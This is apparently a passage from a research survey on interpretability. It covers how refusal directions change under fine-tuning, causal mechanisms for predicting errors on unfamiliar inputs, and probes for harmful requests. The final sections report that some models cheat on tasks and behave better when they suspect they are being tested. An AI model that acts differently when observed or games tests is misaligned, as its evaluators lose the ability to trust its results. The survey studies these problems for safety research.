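A researcher could compare the starting and tuned models using the earlier test of how each model reads a feature, but would have to measure the effect along each path separately, because the total can stay the same when the individual effects change. For example, suppose a feature adds 1.0 to the logit difference through each of two heads before fine-tuning, then 1.5 through one and 0.5 through the other afterward. The total is 2.0 in both models, so only the separate measurements show that the tuned model uses the feature differently.

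## Does the mechanism of refusal survive changes in training?

Researchers have studied the internal mechanisms behind refusal of harmful requests more closely than those behind any other safety behaviour. Developers train chat models to refuse, and they or their customers often fine-tune those models again for fields such as medicine, law or finance. Anyone who understood how the original model refused then needs to know whether the fine-tuned model still refuses in the same way.

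### A precedent from toxic language

Early evidence came from a related behaviour, avoiding toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium to avoid such language using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model's toxicity score on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Before this training, they had looked for the source of the toxicity. An MLP block's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input:

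MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such vectors in each of its 24 layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then selected the 128 vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these promote insults or swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the toxicity score to 0.305, so the vectors influence what the model writes.

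DPO left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. All the model's weights, including these vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. But their coefficients fell because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which then activated the vectors less strongly. A small targeted edit brought toxicity back to its old level, which confirms that the vectors still worked.

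Anyone who compared only the weights would have concluded that training had changed almost nothing. The result resembles the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found around an old counting skill, except that the change was spread across many layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues suggest that the change was spread out because DPO discourages large departures from the original model, but they did not test this. Their training data may also have favoured this result, since they used the same probe to generate the toxic examples. GPT-2 medium did not routinely refuse requests, so the experiment is a precedent but not direct evidence about refusal.

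### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the measurement that most later studies use. They examined 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each one on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream in every layer, at the few token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer and position, they calculated a difference of means:

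r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

If the stream had two coordinates and the averages for the two kinds of instruction were (5, 2) and (1, 2), r would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first coordinate.

A model with 30 layers and five such positions gives 150 candidate directions, and subtraction alone can't show which of them affect refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore used a separate set of instructions to intervene on each candidate, and kept the one that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model much. Across the 13 models, suppressing the chosen direction made refusals of harmful requests much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, with the direction added, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could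 be dangerous.

These interventions are good evidence that the direction affects refusal but, as Joshi and colleagues warned, they don't show that it is the whole mechanism. They also don't show that it represents refusal itself, because the subtraction captures anything that differs on average between the two sets of instructions, including subject matter and wording. The direction could instead represent an earlier step, such as recognising that a request is harmful.

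Probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts even in a model that doesn't refuse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on three base models that had received no safety training. These probes had AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built from those base models. A researcher who tracked only this separation could therefore report a stable refusal mechanism in a model that had never learned to refuse.

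### Three ways of teaching refusal

If the data and the base model largely determined the mechanism, different training methods should produce much the same one. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning on suitable answers.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, where the training answers first reason about whether the request is safe.
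- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation).

Both supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 4,000 concerned safety. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it. Because ORPO was trained on different data, comparisons with it are less clean than the comparison between the two supervised methods.

The methods also differed in how well they worked. On a benchmark of 420 attempts to obtain harmful answers from Llama, 65.5% succeeded against the base model, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after reasoning-augmented fine-tuning and 1.2% after ORPO. Some internal differences may therefore reflect how firmly a model refuses, regardless of the training method.

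#### Directions

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for every layer from 256 pairs of prompts. In all three families, each training method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from the other methods'. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from reasoning-augmented training.

Sampling error doesn't seem to explain these differences. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine similarity between the supervised and ORPO directions fell to 0.72, whereas recalculating a direction from resampled prompts gave similarities above 0.9. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, resampling gave similarities of only 0.7 to 0.8, so small differences there mean little. Resampling prompts also doesn't show how much two training runs with the same method would differ. The researchers used one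 random seed throughout, and repeating each method with several seeds would show how large that variation is.

#### Components

To find the components involved, they patched whole layers and selected the five with the largest effects. Within those layers, they patched the MLP blocks and the five attention heads that ranked highest in a quick estimate. In the table, positive numbers mark components that support refusal, and negative numbers mark components that work against it.

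| Base model | Supervised | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 30.25 has the largest effect (−0.33) | MLP block 31 dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects everywhere (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP block 39 dominates (−0.44) | Similar effects everywhere (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP blocks support refusal | MLP block 31 opposes refusal (−0.36) | MLP block 32 has a large effect (+0.48) |

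Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning-augmented training produces a distinct kind of computation, in which a few MLP blocks have large and uneven effects. This pattern recurs in all three model families, but the block with the largest effect promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in the other two. The results therefore don't show that the three models learned the same mechanism.

Part of the difference may arise because the reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models write out their reasoning before they answer. At the end of the prompt, they are about to start reasoning, while the other models are about to refuse or comply. This can't fully explain the difference for Llama, which often refused direct harmful requests without any visible reasoning.

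The component results are also incomplete, because a head or MLP block outside the five selected layers could matter without appearing in the table, and some of the rankings are unreliable. Resampling the prompts hardly changed the ranking for reasoning-trained Gemma (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the correlations for the supervised and ORPO versions were 0.45 and 0.39. Those two models have many components with similar effects, so their order changes easily. Two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma model also gave different refusal results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%).

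The directions still differ enough to make transfer between training methods doubtful. A refusal mechanism found in one chat model may be of little use for predicting how another refuses, even if both started from the same base model.

### What later fine-tuning does to refusal

A model that already refuses and then receives further training is a different case, because it begins with a working mechanism. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, describe that mechanism as a region of activation space called a refusal cone. Instead of one direction, the cone contains every combination

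α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₖbₖ, with no α below zero

where the b's are directions associated with refusal. Fine-tuning could then weaken refusal in at least three ways:

- Activations on harmful prompts drift away from the region. Asif and Amiri measure the cosine similarity between each activation and its projection onto the original refusal directions.
- The region itself moves. They extract a new one from the tuned model and compare the space it spans with the original. The distance is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they are at right angles.
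- The region becomes brittle because activations come to depend mainly on one of its directions. A small disturbance could then be enough to stop the refusal.

They found all three in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The baseline in this experiment freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations. RefusalGuard, their own method, adds a penalty for edits along the refusal directions.

| | Before fine-tuning | After standard training | After RefusalGuard |
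|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to original refusal directions | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Distance between old and new regions | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Average share of the most active direction | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Success rate of harmful requests | 7% | 41% | 12% |

With four directions, an even split would give each a share of 0.25, so the original model used them almost equally. Asif and Amiri also measured how much of the training update lay along the refusal directions. This share, which they call task-safety interference, rose from 0.12 to 0.46.

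All the measures changed steadily over the same 1,000 steps, so their agreement with the success rate doesn't show which change weakened refusal, or whether any of them did. The 0.00 in the table comes from comparing a region with itself, so it isn't a noise floor.

Varying the penalty provides stronger evidence, because it manipulates the geometry instead of only observing how it changes. As Asif and Amiri raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, similarity to the original directions rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 41% to 7%. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. Still, the penalty affects several properties at once, and any restriction on training might preserve some of the old behaviour. Protecting an equally large set of random directions would help separate these explanations.

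Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on medical exam questions, harmful requests succeeded 33% to 38% of the time on three benchmarks. With RefusalGuard, they succeeded 4% to 5% of the time, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

#### Where the mechanism fails

Lee, Lee and colleagues studied six chat models after further training had removed most of their refusals. Probes from the original models still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUCs of 0.750 to 0.995. But with their original thresholds, the probes were at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 measurements, because the scores had shifted. The models kept much more of the information about harm than of the refusal behaviour that depends on it.

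The researchers then used a form of cross-model patching. While a tuned model wrote its answer, they replaced the activations in one layer with the original model's activations on the same text. This restored refusal when the layer was beyond a certain depth, whereas activations from a harmless prompt did not. The tuned model's later layers could evidently still turn the right activations into a refusal, so the loss of refusal came mainly from earlier layers.

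That location can change depending on which layers are trained. When Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the earlier layers and repeated the training, the models still largely stopped refusing, but in Llama-3.1-8B the depth at which patching restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Further training can therefore disrupt refusal in different places, so knowing where it failed in one tuned model doesn't establish where it will fail in the next.

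### Reusing the starting model's direction

The original model's refusal direction might remain useful after fine-tuning if later layers still respond to the original activations. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five fine-tuned models, three from Llama-2-chat (medicine, law and finance) and two from Gemma-2-9B-it (medicine and finance). Their method edits one layer's weights to strengthen its output along the original model's refusal direction, mainly on harmful inputs.

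They first repeated the search for the best direction in every tuned model. The selected layer, token position or both changed in all five. In the Llama models, the layer moved from 14 to 12 or 13. In the medical Gemma model, it moved from 31 to 21, while in the financial one only the position changed. Some of these shifts may only reflect near-ties between candidate directions.

In the medical Llama model, they compared the old and new directions at both layers, using a simpler version of the edit. The scores below are success rates for an automated attack that adds optimised text to harmful requests.

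| Direction | Layer edited | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31% |
| Starting model's | Layer selected in the tuned model | 4% |
| Starting model's | Layer selected in the starting model | 20% |
| Tuned model's | Layer selected in the tuned model | 25% |
| Tuned model's | Layer selected in the starting model | 27% |

Surprisingly, the old direction worked much better than the tuned model's own, but only at the new layer. Token position seems to matter. The search had found the new direction four tokens before the end of the prompt and the old one at the last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. At that last token, an edit along the old direction responded much more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, while an edit along the new direction responded similarly to both.

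This comparison covers only one model, and the advantage may not be specific to the old direction. Subtracting the old direction from the new one gave a third direction, which also reduced the attack's success to 4% at the new layer, though it did worse on the other tests. On one of those tests, every edit increased the attack success rate, from 1.4% to between 1.8% and 8.0%.

The full method reduced the success rate of harmful requests about the model's own field in all five cases. The rate fell from 72% to 7% for the financial Gemma model but only from 8.5% to 7.0% for the financial Llama model. False refusals of ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. The researchers adjusted the strength of the edit for each model, so the results don't show that one setting would work for a new model.

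Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues also investigated why the medical Llama model needed the edit. On harmful prompts, the selected layer wrote about a quarter less along each refusal direction than the same layer in the starting model. This drop came almost entirely from a weaker signal from earlier layers, not from changes to the layer's own weights. The hypothetical model described above is similar, since it still reads a feature normally but writes it more weakly.

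Results from safety training also suggest that old refusal directions can outlast many updates. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests directions found at different stages of training in three models. When added to the final model, between four and six directions per model still reduced compliance with harmless requests below 80%. Since several directions had this effect, the survival of one doesn't account for the whole mechanism. Re-estimating a direction can also be difficult. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that continual updates during fine-tuning produced unstable estimates that often failed to control refusal, so the study kept a direction calculated in advance.

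### When to rely on an earlier finding

When a model is fine-tuned from a chat model with a known refusal direction, that direction is a reasonable first candidate to test in the tuned model. Results from the five domain-tuned models support this, although the direction may work best in a different layer. There is much less reason to reuse it in a model that learned to refuse separately, especially through a different training method.

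Before relying on the refusal direction in a tuned model, a researcher should test its effect there, search again for the best layer and token position, and compare it with a direction newly estimated from that model. The test prompts should include harmful requests from the model's new field and harmless requests that resemble them. If the direction is also used as a detector, it needs a new threshold.

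Even if a direction passes these tests, the model may no longer refuse. In the medical Llama model, the old direction was still effective when the researchers strengthened it, but the signal the model had been producing along it was too weak. A developer therefore has to measure refusals directly after every round of fine-tuning. If refusals drop, the old direction can help explain why and perhaps help restore them.

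## Does knowing a mechanism help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A developer can measure refusals after every round of fine-tuning, but only on the prompts in the test set. Researchers hope that knowing a mechanism will help them predict what a model does on other prompts. For example, they used the IOI algorithm to predict, correctly, that GPT-2 small would do worse when both names repeat. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more broadly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used mechanisms identified in earlier research to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to unfamiliar prompts were wrong.

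### Five tasks with partly known mechanisms

For each task, they started from a simple causal model of how the network gets from the prompt to the answer, with one or two intermediate variables that matter:

- IOI: the variable is the position of the right name, first or second.
- PriceTag asks whether a price lies between two bounds. The variables are the results of two checks, one against each bound.
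- RAVEL asks which country a city is in, and the variable is the country.
- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The variable is the position of the chosen option, and the causal model leaves open how the network works out the answer.
- UnlearnHP tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, then asks which book a passage comes from. The variable is whether to refuse. An answer counts as correct if it names neither the books nor their author.

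They then changed each task in two ways that made the model less accurate but should not have changed how to solve the task. In PriceTag, for example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. In IOI, they replaced common American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters.

Distributed alignment search finds where the network stores a variable. It takes two familiar prompts that the model answers correctly and copies the part of the activation that lies in some subspace from one run into the other. It adjusts the subspace until the output changes as the causal model predicts. In the IOI task, the search found the position variable in a 256-dimensional subspace in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

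### Two ways to predict errors

The first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable still does its job when taken from the new prompt. For IOI it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activation in the position subspace.
2. Insert the saved activation into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Work out what each run should now output. If the new prompt's variable stands for "first", each run should give the first name in its own sentence.
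4. Calculate the share of runs that do so. If nearly all of them do, predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. If few do, predict that it is wrong.

Using several familiar prompts averages out the influence of everything else in the activation. In step 3, the researcher can take the expected position either from the new prompt or from the model's own answer to it. Only the second would be useful in practice, because anyone who can identify the right position from the prompt already knows the right answer.

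Value probing takes less compute. The researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from its subspace, then applies it to the new prompt. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, this suggests that the subspace clearly encodes one value, and the method predicts a correct answer. At 0.55, it predicts an error. The classifier would also give a high probability if the subspace clearly encoded the wrong value, so the method can miss errors of this kind.

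Huang and colleagues compared both with methods that ignore the causal model. One uses the language model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the first few tokens of its answer. Another is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Half the answers in each test set were right. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

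| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| PriceTag, typos | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| IOI, reworded as a story | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
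| RAVEL, template in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" | 65% → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, added distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
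| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
| Average on changed prompts | | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.862 |
| Average on familiar prompts | | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.773 | 0.904 |

On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation was barely better than the last-token probe. On changed prompts, the probe's average fell by 0.17, while counterfactual simulation's fell by only 0.04.

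A separate test on RAVEL varied the size of the shift. The researchers gave the model two worked examples with cities from a single country, then asked about a city elsewhere. Examples from Vietnam hardly affected the model's accuracy, while examples from Suriname lowered it the most. The AUC of the confidence score fell from 0.90 with the Vietnam examples to 0.69 with the Suriname examples, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95.

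### Why causal features might predict better

Many internal features correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, but the network may not use all of them. A probe trained only on these prompts can rely on an unused feature, and it will then fail if new prompts break the correlation between that feature and the answer. A feature that the network computes with should stay informative as long as the network keeps solving the task in the same way. This applies the reasoning behind invariant causal prediction (ICP) to the parts of a network.

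Comparing the same type of probe at different locations is the cleanest test of this explanation, because only the location changes. Averaged over the ten shifts, the probe's AUC was 0.684 on parts of the activation that the causal model treats as background, 0.714 on the last token, and 0.781 at the location of the causal variables. Moving the probe from the last token to the causal variables therefore helps, but it closes less than half of the gap between the last-token probe and counterfactual simulation. The rest of the gap comes from testing what the variable does instead of training a classifier on it.

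Huang and colleagues found that some representations in earlier layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, so a causal role isn't enough to make a representation useful for prediction. They suggest that the network computes these early representations easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Counterfactual simulation beat every other method on eight of the ten shifts, but the size of its lead also depends on the comparison. It averaged 0.14 over the confidence score, but only 0.06 over the best method that ignores the causal model, chosen with hindsight for each shift. Two shifts, the lira sign and the Chinese names, account for about 70% of that smaller lead. On UnlearnHP with longer passages, a version of the confidence score that uses only the answer's tokens reached 0.931, compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation.

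The advantage was smallest on the tasks whose mechanisms researchers understood least. On MMLU, law and algebra questions share little besides their multiple-choice format, so the causal model covers only the last step. The variables for MMLU and UnlearnHP are also located at the last token of the prompt, where researchers would apply an ordinary probe anyway.

Counterfactual simulation also has to run the model on each new prompt before it can predict anything about the answer, so it can flag a likely error as it happens but can't list in advance the kinds of prompt that will cause errors. Every shift in the study should leave the right method of solution unchanged, and the weights stayed fixed, so the results don't show how well counterfactual simulation would work after fine-tuning, when the variable may have moved.

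### Probes that learned the wrong thing

Probes that detect harmful requests can go wrong when nobody checks which features they rely on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the last layer's activation at the last token in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate.

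On other datasets they missed most harmful requests. They flagged between 0% and 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench, although every prompt in both collections is malicious. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, and a new one might have recovered part of the loss. The study doesn't report AUC, which would measure performance across all thresholds.

Several experiments suggest that the probes had learned how malicious prompts in these datasets are phrased:

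- Classifiers that only count words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and most were above 95%. (The study did not test them on new datasets, so we don't know whether they would have failed as badly.)
- Probes on the first layer, where the model has done almost no computation, were already 94% to 98% accurate on the original data.
- A language model rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless.
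- When the language model then paraphrased these harmless prompts, so that they no longer had the form of the originals, the probes recognised 83% to 100% of them.

The training data were also partly responsible for the probes' failures. They contained no harmless requests phrased like malicious ones, so training did not penalise a probe for relying on phrasing. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on datasets where the probes failed. The models could evidently determine whether a request was harmful, but a probe may not find this information in the activations if the model computes it only when asked.

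Some probes carry over to new inputs. Tsatsos cites Bergen and colleagues (2026), whose probes for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) worked in test environments they were not trained on. Tsatsos's own probes also outperformed a text classifier on a second set of prompts, though by a smaller margin than on the first.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on Gemma-2-9B handle shifted data better when they use a few recognisable concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of thousands of raw coordinates. For each of 113 classification tasks, they selected the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. For eight of the tasks, they also built shifted test sets, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon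 characters. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did better overall on the shifted data.

Part of the reason was that the SAE probes included irrelevant features. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the eight selected features included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and a probe using only the top-ranked feature scored 0.024 higher in AUC on the shifted data than a probe using all eight. On a task about logical entailment, the gain was 0.052.

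The result from Kantamneni and colleagues is compatible with the findings on causal features, because they selected features that correlated with the labels. A feature with a clear description can be as incidental to the task as a raw coordinate. In addition, their probes classified the text, whereas counterfactual simulation predicts the model's own errors, and knowing what the model uses matters more for that.

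### Is success on a well-chosen task enough?

Both sides of a dispute about how to judge interpretability methods cite the failure of SAE probes under distribution shift. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now judges its methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet, such as evaluating future models reliably. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about progress towards that goal.

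The team's best argument is its own experience. In 2024 it spent much of its time improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations for a given sparsity, and it made progress on this without learning whether SAEs were useful for anything. It had also predicted that SAE probes would generalise better because their features are easier to interpret. This theory about internal structure was reasonable, but a test on a practical task showed that it was mostly wrong.

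The second argument is that partial understanding can be enough. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising the tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This revealed the problem even though they had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and nobody had a full account of the mechanism behind it.

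Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would do equally well on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. No amount of looking at the filings or weighing them will distinguish the two, but a magnet will. They argue that the SAE probes failed because the training data did not determine which features should generalise, and that causal analysis would have revealed this beforehand and shown what kind of data was needed.

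The probes for harmful requests fit this argument well. A probe that detects harm and a probe that detects phrasing would both be 99% accurate on the original data, so collecting more data of that kind would not have shown which one the researchers had. The rewritten prompts could show this, because the two kinds of probe would perform differently on them.

A pragmatist can answer that rewriting the prompts was a practical test on a different distribution, and that nobody needed a causal theory to think of it. Google DeepMind recommends such tests, warning that a lie detector which catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues also concede that the counterfactual guarantees sought by the causal approach are exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice, and counterfactual simulation helped little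 on MMLU, the task closest to ordinary use.

For most purposes the disagreement matters less than it seems, because researchers can often collect prompts like those the model will receive and test a method on them. If the method keeps working, it needs no further justification. The causal side has the better argument when such prompts are unavailable. Any claim about untested inputs then depends on an assumption about what stays the same, and researchers can examine that assumption only if someone has stated it. Huang and colleagues partly support both sides, since they used a practical task to show that causal knowledge helps.

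### When deployment is an environment nobody sampled

If a model misbehaves on none of 3,000 test prompts, we can be 95% confident that it would misbehave on fewer than about 0.1% of prompts drawn the same way (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). This bound doesn't apply to prompts drawn differently.

The usual remedy is to sample more widely. This is much harder if the model can recognise a test, because its belief that it is being tested then affects its behaviour, and it holds that belief in nearly every test. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that this problem occurs in practice. Monitoring a model in use might catch some of what such tests miss, but this may be getting harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that let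 monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

If a model can recognise tests, its test results could greatly understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, it will misbehave in 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%, of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, it will misbehave there 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, of the time. Reporting the unsuspecting runs separately would help, but 1,000 test runs would include only 50 of them. Even if the model behaved well in all 50, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could be as high as 6%. Those 50 runs may also differ from real use in other ways.

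A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently, so its suspicion alone doesn't show that the test results are misleading. The property that matters is evaluation invariance, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines as the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's own audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded from internal readings that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

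peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and the line may work partly as a hint to behave well. Still, it suggests that two successive models can differ greatly in how much their behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested, so researchers would have to measure this again for each release.

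Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that a model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation.

Adding a line to the prompt can make a model more certain that it is in a test, but it is harder to convince a suspicious model that it isn't. Intervening on activations, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, may create the missing condition, in which the model believes the situation is real. For this to work, the direction that researchers subtract must represent the model's belief about being tested, and subtracting it must not change anything else that affects the behaviour. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty, since a rise in misbehaviour might be a side effect of disturbing the network. One control would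 be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If those also raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%, the original result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.
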